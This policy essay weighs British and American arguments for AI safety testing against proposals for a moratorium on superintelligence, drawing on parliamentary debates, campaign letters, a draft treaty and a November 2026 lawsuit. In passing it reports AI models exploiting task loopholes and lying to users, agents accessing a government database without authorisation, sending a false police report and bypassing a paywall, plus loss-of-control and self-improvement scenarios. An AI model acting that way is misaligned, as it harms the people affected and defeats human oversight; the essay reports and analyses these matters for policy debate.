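Sunak closed the Bletchley summit in November 2023 by announcing that like-minded governments and AI companies had agreed to work together on testing new models before release. He said that the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity". In a December 2025 debate, the minister Narayan said that companies had used AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards in areas such as hacking and biological weapons development (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety*, 2025).

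After a developer fixes a weakness that AISI's red team reported, the team attacks again. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed about 40 times as long to get around the second model's safeguards against biological misuse, but they still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

Testing appeals to ministers because it is already happening. A treaty could take years to negotiate and might fail, while a repaired safeguard protects people as soon as the developer installs it. Access before release has also become fairly routine for important models. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June 2026 that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and that this had helped identify risks in advance.

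But "safer" here means safer than the same model without the repair. A new model can have better safeguards than the last one and still be more dangerous, if its ability to hack or design pathogens has grown faster than its safeguards have improved. Ministers have not published a comparison that would show whether this has happened.

A moratorium would not stop anyone from testing the models that already exist. The need for testing is therefore an argument against a halt only if the halt would damage that testing. It might, because companies give AISI access voluntarily and could give less to a government that was trying to shut down their main line of research. A legal right of access would remove most of this risk.

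Leong made a stronger claim in February 2026, when he told peers that AISI tested models against "clear red lines, including autonomous self-replication and deception" (Westminster Brief, 2026). Such testing would be close to a conditional moratorium if crossing a red line led to a halt, but Leong named no consequence, and AISI's evaluations are not pass/fail tests.

### Existing regulators and the point of use

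In the December debate Narayan said the government wanted to regulate the "vast majority" of AI at the point of use, because that was where the risk arose and action was "most feasible". The same model may help one customer write a poem and another read an X-ray, and a halt on the model would stop both uses. The medicines regulator knows what makes a diagnostic tool unsafe, and the financial regulator knows how lending can go wrong. A single AI regulator would have to learn both fields.

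Regulators have some powers and have begun to use them. Lloyd mentioned guidance on data protection and a review of AI in financial services. Leong noted that Ofcom, which enforces online safety law, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its revenue, whichever is greater. Three days before the moratorium debate, Lloyd told peers in an exchange on the parliamentary website Westminster Brief that AISI's findings would inform these regulators' work.

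It is less certain how well this protects people in practice. Narayan said that equality law prevents AI-driven discrimination in hiring and lending. The Labour MP Sarah Russell, a specialist equality lawyer, replied that she knew of no British case on that kind of algorithmic bias. If there are none, the law may be deterring employers, or victims may be unable to find out that an algorithm rejected them.

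Point-of-use regulation is poorly suited to the risk of loss of control. When a company uses an unreleased model to help build the next one, there is no patient, borrower or customer, and no sector regulator is responsible for oversight. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked Leong whether the policy gave developers of general AI a free pass. Leong replied that AI had several levels, including infrastructure, data and models, and that the government was still working out at which of them to regulate. Leong thereby conceded that point-of-use regulation does not yet cover the systems that a moratorium would target. Ministers also describe the policy as one for the "vast majority" of AI, which leaves open what to do about the rest.

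### Benefits that a halt would forfeit

Every minister in these debates mentions AI's benefits, and medicine is the usual example. Lord Patel gave the most specific argument in the January debate. He said scientists now have to learn how each protein in the body causes or prevents disease, and they won't do it quickly unless the technology is allowed to develop. Burnham, the prime minister, also appealed to AI's benefits in November. He cited health research and productivity and expected "huge societal gains" within the next decade, according to a transcript published by the MP who questioned him (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

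Advocates of a halt sometimes give too little weight to the harm of delay. People die every day of diseases that better tools might cure, and those deaths are certain, whereas a catastrophe is only possible. A moratorium that delayed a cancer treatment by ten years would kill people as surely as an accident would, though nobody could name them.

The benefits lost to a halt would depend on what it covers. The protein example comes from AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Lord Tarassenko called it superhuman but narrow, and a moratorium on superintelligence would not affect it. Many of the British government's hopes for AI also rest on narrow systems. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Narayan told MPs in July that Britain was concentrating on areas such as computer vision, drug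 discovery and new materials, rather than spending large sums of public money on a frontier language model.

Useful narrow tools are hard to separate from dangerous general ones, though. General-purpose models now do original research, as OpenAI's collection of mathematics showed in October, and some of the medical gains may come from them. A halt on all large training runs would give up those gains, while a halt on superintelligence alone would give up fewer of them, at least until companies ran out of new uses for the models they could still legally build.

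### Influence and security if rivals carry on

Kendall (2026) made the harshest British attack on a pause in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. She called a pause a "double betrayal" of British talent and British interests. She argued that nations once pulled ahead through their navies, railways and power grids, and now do so through AI, which brings both wealth and military power. She warned that if Britain retreated, other nations would exploit the technology to its disadvantage. She said Britain could not choose a world without AI, only whether to help shape the technology.

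Lord Markham, a Conservative, made a starker version of the security argument in the Lords. He argued that North Korea had obtained nuclear weapons even though they need large, visible factories, and that superintelligent AI would be easier to build and hide. He thought whoever built it first would probably take everything, and that a "one-sided moratorium" would restrain the West while its worst enemies carried on. He may have exaggerated how easily a small group such as al-Qaeda could hide frontier training, which takes a data centre full of specialised chips, but his argument also applies to China.

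Apart from any security benefit, a country that hosts AI companies and employs respected testers is listened to when others write the rules. Leong said that Britain's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere were meant to give it access to their models and influence over how they were developed. Narayan told the committee in July that he wanted "leverage" so that Britain could shape the technology in line with its values. That leverage has limits, as AISI found in September when the White House asked companies to withhold new models from it for 17 days.

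These arguments are strong against a purely British halt, which would hardly affect the American and Chinese companies that build most frontier models. But ministers have weakened the argument by playing down how much Britain has to lose. At the Labour conference in autumn 2026, Narayan said that the country had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made training such models illegal. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told the reporter that Narayan was overstating the legal position. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban.

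If Narayan is right that nobody can build superintelligence in Britain, a law against building it there would betray very little and prevent very little. Its main value would be to encourage other countries to follow, and supporters made this case for a bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, describes the bill as a first step towards international rules. The government said that it did not consider the bill the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

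### The American case

For the United States, the argument about rivals is much more serious, because an American halt would stop the leading companies. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that restricting AI now would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations and unfairly favour the companies already in the lead. He said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company.

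This suspicion has some basis, because a freeze on new training runs would leave today's leaders with the best models and prevent newcomers from overtaking them. But a long freeze would also hurt the leaders, whose value depends largely on the better models that investors expect them to build.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 argues that whichever country has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The plan still has CAISI test frontier models for national security risks. US policy is therefore similar to Britain's, although US officials sound far less worried than British ones.

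David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, has attacked the case for a slowdown directly. In August 2025 he argued that the "doomers" had predicted one model would improve itself and leave all the others behind, but the leading models had instead clustered at similar levels. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time, and the clustering has largely persisted. But AISI's directors now consider recursive self-improvement a much nearer prospect, and several companies could reach it at about the same time. In October 2025 Sacks also accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Even if true, that accusation has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

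Trump rejected restrictions in three posts on 14 September 2026, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the race to slow down. *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Whoever wins AI — wins!" Trump also wrote that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory powers" over the companies, and warned against killing "the Golden Goose". He didn't specify the powers, and his executive order in June ruled out using its provisions to create a compulsory licence.

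A lead over China would not protect the United States from a system that nobody can control, and China would have the same reason to avoid building one. Officials in Washington seem to accept that the two countries share at least some of the danger. In October 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI companies had to own their risks and that the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). The proposal shows that the administration has not ruled out all cooperation, despite its talk of winning, but it doesn't show that a joint halt is achievable, because exchanging warnings is far easier than checking that a rival has stopped training.

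### Safety research needs frontier models

In the exchange three days before the moratorium debate, Lloyd said that AISI's engagement with developers gave it "good insight into what is happening in development today". Ministers usually don't take the point further, but the remark suggests an argument against a halt, which is that some dangers appear only in very capable models and can't be studied without them. Until Mythos completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, for example, researchers could only guess how a model would do it and which defences would slow it down.

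A halt that covered only some countries could also cut AISI off from the most advanced models. Testers in a country that had stopped would have only ageing models to test, while the dangerous ones appeared in countries whose governments had no obligation to give the testers access.

This is a good reason not to freeze research too early. It is less persuasive now, because existing models are capable enough to show many of the problems that worry safety researchers, including agents that attack real targets during tests. Researchers could study these models for years without building stronger ones, and a global halt would give them time to catch up. But they could not check whether their methods work on systems that do not yet exist. A moratorium that ends when scientists prove that superintelligence is safe might therefore never end unless it allows some closely supervised experiments.

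### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the arguments fit together. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% if governments do nothing. Suppose also that tests have a 60% chance of giving a warning in time, and that governments have a 50% chance of acting on the warning and preventing the disaster. Testing then removes 30% of the risk (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3), which lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 3.5%.

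Suppose that one country halting without testing removes only a tenth of the risk, because its rivals continue, and that a global halt removes nine tenths. The remaining tenth comes from cheating and accidents with existing systems.

| Policy | Share of the risk removed | Chance of catastrophe that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No action | None | 5% |
| Halt by one country | 10% | 4.5% |
| Testing and research | 30% | 3.5% |
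| Global halt | 90% | 0.5% |

Testing reduces the risk much more than a halt by one country. If governments act on half of the warnings they receive, only one warning in five has to arrive in time for testing to match the halt. A tenth is probably too high an estimate of the share of risk a British halt would remove and too low for an American one, which could gain the world several months. But even an American halt would have to remove almost a third of the risk to match testing.

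The result is reversed when testing is compared with the global halt. To do as well, testing would have to remove nine tenths of the risk. That would require roughly a 95% chance of a timely warning and a 95% chance of effective action, and few people who work on evaluations would promise either.

A minister could object that a global halt might never happen. Suppose the governments in the example neglect testing to negotiate one, and are back at 5% if the talks fail. Negotiating is still the better choice if its chance of success is more than one in three. If they keep testing while they negotiate, they risk much less, because failure leaves them at 3.5%. They could still end up worse off if the talks themselves did harm, for example by making companies rush to finish training before a deadline.

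The table also leaves out the benefits that a halt would delay, which are the governments' strongest argument against a global halt. Suppose the catastrophe would kill 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity. The difference between 3.5% and 0.5% then amounts to 24 million lives on average. If more capable AI would otherwise save three million lives a year, a global halt lasting more than eight years would lose more lives than it saved. If the catastrophe were human extinction, the break-even point would be about 80 years, even without counting future generations. People who disagree about a moratorium may therefore agree on every probability in the table and differ only about how bad the catastrophe would be or how much good the technology would do.

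On these assumptions, the case for testing is much stronger against a halt by one country than against the international moratorium that Lord Hunt asked about. Ministers have mostly argued against a halt by Britain alone. Kendall's "double betrayal", for example, describes Britain stopping while others continue. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Sobel's ban and to seek an international agreement through Britain's G20 presidency (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government's published objection was to the bill. That month, the former minister Darren Jones called for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence. A Cabinet Office spokesperson quoted in the same report by AJ Bell said that Britain had the best-funded AI security institute in the world, which is not a reason to reject a treaty.

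Burnham has since moved towards international rules, but not towards a halt. The Prime Minister's Office says that AISI will publish proposals for new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and that the Budget put another £500 million into frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement does not mention a pause. But Burnham is already asking rival governments to bind themselves to common principles on AI, so he can't reject a moratorium merely because it would need their agreement. He would have to explain why they might accept his standards but refuse a halt. Lloyd's reply in January did not mention plausible reasons such as the difficulty of checking compliance or the attitude of the White House.

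## The case for a moratorium on superintelligence

Lord Hunt asked ministers about an international moratorium, but campaigners have proposed very different kinds of halt. The mildest would have interrupted work at a few companies for six months, while the strictest would stop most frontier training worldwide, possibly for decades.

### What campaigners have asked for

The two best-known appeals are *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) and the *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), both from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. ControlAI, which lobbies politicians, has a programme of legislation. The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit.

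| Request | What it would stop | For how long | What would end it | Who backs it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The passing of time, with new safety protocols ready by then | 31,810 people, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk |
| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | No set period | Not before broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | 134,015 people, including Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon |
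| ControlAI's programme | Deliberate development of superintelligence, and some dangerous abilities | 20 years, in the group's 2024 plan *A Narrow Path* | International oversight, then a science of controllable AI | More than 100 British parliamentarians support the campaign |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs, and research leading towards superintelligence | "Potentially decades" | A decision by the treaty's governing council, at first the US and China | Its four authors, but no government so far |

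In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked companies to voluntarily pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't do so quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the pause to write safety protocols strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the organisers did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. The companies did not pause. By 2025 about 30 models had passed the scale of training that GPT-4 was the first to reach, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), so the same limit today would cover many ordinary products.

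The 2025 statement is a single sentence, which helps explain why such a mixed group signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported five Nobel laureates among the signatories, along with religious leaders and political figures from the left and the right. The signatories did not say who would judge whether a scientific consensus existed. The prohibition might never end if a few prominent doubters could block a consensus, but if a simple majority were enough, it might end while Hinton and Bengio still objected. The condition about public support would keep superintelligence illegal for as long as the public did not want it, even if every scientist thought it safe.

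In the debate recorded in Hansard, Lord Clement-Jones said ControlAI's programme would ban superintelligence, prohibit dangerous capabilities, require developers to demonstrate safety before deployment and license advanced AI. A politician could support the last three measures and still oppose the ban. The ban would also cover only "deliberate" development, which leaves a gap because a company could reach superintelligence while trying only to build an AI that is better at programming.

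MIRI's treaty tries to close that gap by limiting how much computation developers may use, whatever they say they are building. Training runs of more than 10^22 arithmetic operations would need approval and monitoring, and those above 10^24 would be illegal. The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the treaty would permit. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, and because algorithms improve every year, so the same computation produces more capable models. Their treaty would also restrict research into such algorithms.

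MIRI's version of a workable ban on superintelligence would stop companies from training new models as large as the ones they already sell. This might surprise people who signed the 2025 statement, because a ban on superintelligence sounds as if it would allow the next few generations of chatbots.

The treaty has no end date. Governments would review it every three years, and a country could leave with 12 months' notice. Ending the restrictions would require every council member to agree, so either the United States or China could keep them in place. Critics in the forum discussion *New report* complained that this is not an exit plan. One participant replied that the treaty at least creates a body able to change the rules. Negotiators could instead agree on a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for restarting.

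### The argument for halting first

The campaigners' arguments overlap enough to set out as one:

1. A superintelligence that escaped human control could do harm that nobody could reverse.
2. Nobody knows how to control a system that is more capable than the people overseeing it.
3. Competition prevents any single company from stopping for long.
4. Tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but cannot prove that it is safe.
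5. Developers should therefore have to show that superintelligence would be safe before they build it, and governments should forbid it until they do.

Advocates of a moratorium first distinguish superintelligence from other dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues accept that humanity would probably survive disasters such as mass unemployment, cyberattacks and even engineered pathogens, but people who had permanently lost control could not recover and learn from the mistake. Lord Hunt pointed out that AISI itself had warned in December 2025 that the worst case was a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Ministers can hardly dismiss the possibility as something campaigners invented, although AISI did not say how likely it was.

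Scher and colleagues support the second step by pointing to failures in much easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving answers that developers tried to block. Models also exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite training meant to prevent both. These failures are good evidence that current methods are unreliable with current models, but weaker evidence that reliable methods won't arrive in time, a claim Scher and colleagues acknowledge they don't fully defend. The AISI directors' letter to Burnham makes the narrower claim that there is no reliable evidence today's techniques will be adequate. That may be enough for the campaigners if they can establish that developers should carry the burden of proof.

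The third step explains why campaigners want governments to act instead of just appealing to companies' consciences. Lord Hunt said each company feels compelled to move faster because its competitors are doing the same. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at Davos in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, which commits him to nothing until they do. Companies can stop briefly on their own. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 but, by its own account, resumed on 1 October, after less than two weeks. Agreeing to stop together also carries a legal risk. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a lawsuit accusing four developers of illegally agreeing to slow AI down. A government order would bind all the companies at once without exposing them to that accusation.

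Critics reply that countries, like companies, would each be tempted to carry on while the others stopped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that under certain conditions a moratorium is in a country's own interest. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a government values winning the race at 100 points and rates the harm from losing control of AI at 1,000.

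- If it thinks the chance of losing control is 5%, it can expect to gain 45 points by building superintelligence (95% of 100, minus 5% of 1,000), so it races.
- If it thinks the chance is 20%, it can expect to lose 120 points (80% of 100, minus 20% of 1,000). It would then prefer that nobody built superintelligence, even if it were certain to win.

With these numbers, the government changes its mind when the risk passes about 9%. Persuading leaders that the danger is real could therefore reduce the need for trust between rivals. It can't remove that need, because a government that expects its rival to go ahead anyway may still decide to race.

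British officials accepted the fourth step when they founded AISI and refused to let it certify systems as safe. Superintelligence makes the problem worse because a small trial may be impossible. A drug company can test a new medicine on 20 volunteers before giving it to 20,000 people, so a bad reaction in the trial harms only the volunteers. If a superintelligent system could escape the laboratory, its first serious test would put everyone at risk.

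Placing the burden of proving safety on AI developers then looks like ordinary safety regulation. A new medicine stays off the market until its maker shows that it is safe enough. Scher and colleagues add that governments impose strict rules on nuclear plants for risks hundreds of times less likely than the 10% chance of extinction that many AI researchers give.

The fourth and fifth steps conflict. If no test can prove that a system is safe, no developer can meet the burden of proof by testing, and the moratorium becomes in effect a permanent ban. Campaigners could set a standard short of certainty, as the 2023 signatories did when they borrowed "beyond a reasonable doubt" from the criminal courts. They could also ask for a different kind of evidence, such as a theory of how these systems work that is good enough to predict their behaviour, though no such theory exists yet.

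*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) objects that even if every step of the argument is right, it doesn't follow that the world needs a treaty this year. The book spends much more effort on the danger than on showing that a treaty is the best remedy or that it has to come now. Scher and colleagues do offer a reason to hurry, which is that a halt gets harder to monitor as chips spread and developers learn to do more with fewer of them.

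### Lord Hunt and his supporters

In his speech of 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt asked for less than the wording of his question suggests. He told ministers that he was "no Luddite" and urged them to consider safeguards that would let superintelligence proceed "only in a safe and controllable manner". He also wanted them to seek an international agreement. He conceded that the times were not favourable for proposing one, but pointed out that governments had agreed to limit nuclear and chemical weapons in times at least as turbulent.

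Others went further. Lord Strasburger called a moratorium with binding international regulation "our only hope", however hard it would be to agree and enforce. Baroness Foster asked the government to recognise extinction from superintelligence as a national security priority and to lead efforts to prohibit it. The Bishop of Hereford wanted a moratorium until machines could have wisdom and love as well as intelligence, and people could shut them down safely, which, taken literally, is a harder condition to meet than scientific consensus.

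Lord Clement-Jones's argument is the most useful one in the debate with ministers because it challenges their preference for regulating AI at the point of use. He said that sector regulators cannot control the use of something more intelligent than they are. A medicines regulator can order a hospital to stop using a faulty diagnostic tool, but the order works only if the tool remains where the hospital installed it. His objection does not apply to the rules for ordinary AI products, which neither side proposes to abandon.

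Hunt and Foster both thanked ControlAI for its support. Some of the agreement between their speeches probably comes from a shared briefing, though that doesn't weaken their arguments. Baroness Neville-Jones agreed with Hunt about the danger and called a moratorium "highly desirable", but did not think it possible in the short term.

### The 14-day rule

Hunt took his best historical example from Baroness Harding, who had raised it in the Lords three days earlier. In 1984 a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists should not grow human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament made this law in 1990, and many other countries adopted the same limit. Harding argued that Warnock settled the moral question before the technology arrived, when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. She thought the resulting public confidence gave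 British researchers a competitive advantage.

The two-day figure is probably too low, since a British team reported in 1971 that it had grown embryos for most of a week. But nobody came close to 14 days until 2016, so the limit hardly restricted scientists for three decades. The limit is a good answer to the claim that governments can't sensibly regulate what they don't yet fully understand.

The 14-day rule on embryo research is a weaker model for a moratorium. It is easy to check whether 14 days have passed, but experts might argue for months about whether a system was superintelligent. MIRI's proposed limits on computation are the nearest equivalent, but they would stop work that companies are already doing, which the 14-day rule did not. Countries also did not expect a military advantage from growing embryos for longer, as they might from superintelligence. Harding herself drew a more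 cautious lesson and proposed a commission on the ethics of superintelligence. Lord Tarassenko supported the commission as an alternative to a moratorium.

### What would happen to useful AI

Campaigners deny that they oppose innovation. The 2023 letter's signatories looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which society would enjoy the systems it already had, and the 2025 organisers said AI tools could bring unprecedented health and prosperity. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt argued that Britain could let beneficial applications flourish and apply targeted rules only to the most powerful models.

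MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using existing AI and would permit research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. The treaty's technical body could also authorise specialised training runs, for example for medicine.

This answer is convincing for most narrow tools, which need far less computation than a frontier chatbot. But some, such as the protein-design model ESM3, need a great deal. ESM3 took slightly more than 10^24 operations to train, so under MIRI's treaty its developers would have had to ask for an exemption. The answer is also less convincing for research that relies on general-purpose models. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities" and would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they think racing towards superintelligence would be worse.

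### What the public says it wants

The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults shortly before it released the 2025 statement. The blogger Zvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% agreed and 5% favoured the status quo of fast development without regulation. The 64% combines respondents who said developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable with those who said developers should never build it.

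The wording probably helped the campaigners. Few people will support building something before anyone has shown it is safe, especially when the alternative is no regulation. A January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI asked a more direct question, and 60% of British adults favoured a law against developing AI "smarter than humans". That is better evidence of support for a ban because respondents knew they were choosing one. But neither result shows whether people would accept a halt if China carried on, or if the halt delayed a treatment they needed.

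Signatures are weaker evidence than polls because only supporters sign. But the 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as in 2023, show that the idea has spread well beyond specialists.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to order the halt that governments had declined to impose. Irreplaceable Education Fund filed the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) with Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

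EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes two court orders that the nonprofits want. The first would forbid the companies they are suing to develop or deploy AI more capable than their best systems on the day of filing. The second would stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. The first order goes much further than the 2025 statement because it would block more capable versions of ordinary chatbots as well as superintelligence.

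California's unfair competition law lets courts stop unlawful business practices. The plaintiffs argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a harm to the health or property of the community at large. They must also show that they have lost something themselves, and they claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The state's Supreme Court accepted a similar claim from a doctors' association in 2023, so this part of the case may be stronger than it sounds.

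They cite two kinds of evidence. The first is a list of recent incidents in which, they say, AI agents entered an Australian government health database without authorisation, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall protecting vote-count data in Georgia. The second is statements by the companies and their leaders. Anthropic, for example, told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

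The incidents would be real but fairly small harms, and a judge could respond by ordering tighter security. The case for a complete freeze depends on the larger danger, for which the plaintiffs rely heavily on executives' remarks, some more than ten years old. These remarks make it awkward for the companies to call the danger imaginary, but they don't establish how large it is or that stopping five developers would reduce it.

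All five companies are American, so the order would not bind their Chinese rivals. A court would also have to decide what "more capable" means when a new model is better at programming but worse at something else. No court had ruled by 13 November. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond.

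State governments have asked the courts for less drastic measures than a moratorium, which would let OpenAI continue its work if it met certain conditions. In September, Florida sought an order barring the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued in October, seeking to bar it from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

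## Proposals to slow development under agreed conditions

Some AI developers and researchers oppose a moratorium but don't think testing is enough. They think governments and companies should now build the means to slow frontier development, and use them once a stated condition is met.

Proposals to slow development under agreed conditions predate the alarm of 2026. When OpenAI and Anthropic let outside evaluators examine GPT-4 and early Claude models, the evaluators concluded that those versions lacked sufficiently dangerous abilities. It remained unclear what developers should do if a later test found such abilities. *Coordinated Pausing*, a GovAI paper, explores one response, which is for all frontier developers to pause certain research and development.

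### Five proposals from 2026

Anthropic published its proposal in June, in the statement *When AI builds itself*. The company wanted AI labs, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors, according to *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body that would test frontier models before release. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*.

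More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) at the end of July. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

| Proposal | What would trigger a slowdown | How long it would last | Who would decide | Whom it would bind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
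| Anthropic, June | Models begin building their successors | No set period in Stokel-Walker's summary | The companies, together | AI labs, including Anthropic |
| Hassabis, July | A judgement that the situation is serious enough | Open, though each review before release takes up to 30 days | Presumably the standards body | Frontier labs, voluntarily at first |
| AI Futures Project | No trigger, since the slowdown would start with an international deal | Until 2040 | The major powers, above all the US and China | Companies in all of those countries |
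| Employees' letter, July | None yet | None yet | Governments, once they have the tools | Nobody so far |
| Amodei, November | A new model is much more capable than earlier ones, or safety lags behind capability | 60 to 90 days at first for the first trigger | Congress, then a government agency | Companies at or near the frontier |

Only Amodei's plan specifies both what would trigger a slowdown and how long it would last. Most of the others leave the hardest decision, when to slow down and for how long, until later, when people would probably have to make it in a hurry.

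### The employees' letter

The employees ask for less than anyone else in the table. They write that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. So they want the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, but they don't ask anyone to use them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause".

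A person could sign this letter without ever supporting a slowdown, which partly explains why so many people signed. The organisers listed 1,171 names at first, and the programmer Simon Willison soon reported 1,324. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as well as Amodei. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Even so, people rarely ask a government to prepare restraints on their own work, and the signatories know more than most outsiders about how quickly that work is going.

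The US government already had a crude tool for holding up model releases at short notice. Nolan reports that the Trump administration restricted frontier models in June and July with few published rules. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. These restrictions did not stop a company from using a model internally to build the next one, which is the process the letter is about.

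### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis based his proposed AI watchdog on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight. The industry would provide most of the watchdog's funding, and its board would include independent experts. It would set benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as frontier-class. Developers would share such models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models from any country would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wanted the body to start work before the end of the year.

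The 30 days are for review and would not delay training. Hassabis mentions a slowdown in a single clause, writing that the system could become stricter if necessary, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". He doesn't say what finding would justify a slowdown, or whether a lab could refuse. Semafor described this as a call for a potential "mandated pause", which is stronger than anything in the essay.

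Critics on the forum LessWrong thought the plan much better than nothing but too weak for the danger that Hassabis describes. The discussion *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* argues that FINRA works because a public regulator with legal powers, the Securities and Exchange Commission, backs it, and that Hassabis's body would need an equivalent. It also objects that the plan covers only models that a company intends to release, so a lab that kept its best system for its own research would have nothing to submit.

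### A deliberate delay to 2040

The AI Futures Project goes further than the others because it would have developers slow down without waiting for a warning. Its researchers, who include Thomas Larsen and former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, think the last steps to superintelligence could happen within a year, and want to spread them over perhaps a decade. In their plan, the United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown, and companies in several countries would scale up slowly and in the open. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should publish "everything but the model weights" so outsiders could check their work.

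This proposal is close to a moratorium in practice, since it would prevent superintelligence from being built for over 13 years. It would also need the same agreement between rival powers. Its aim is different, because the researchers expect superintelligence to arrive and want the world to be ready for it. Kokotajlo accepts that governments will probably not listen, but thinks it is still worth recommending "what would actually be good".

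### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, makes the general case for slowing down. It argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently or deceive people effectively, so studying them would have revealed little about dangerous ones. Current models can do both, and Amodei thinks another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He was also alarmed by a swarm of agents' attack on Hugging Face, and feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

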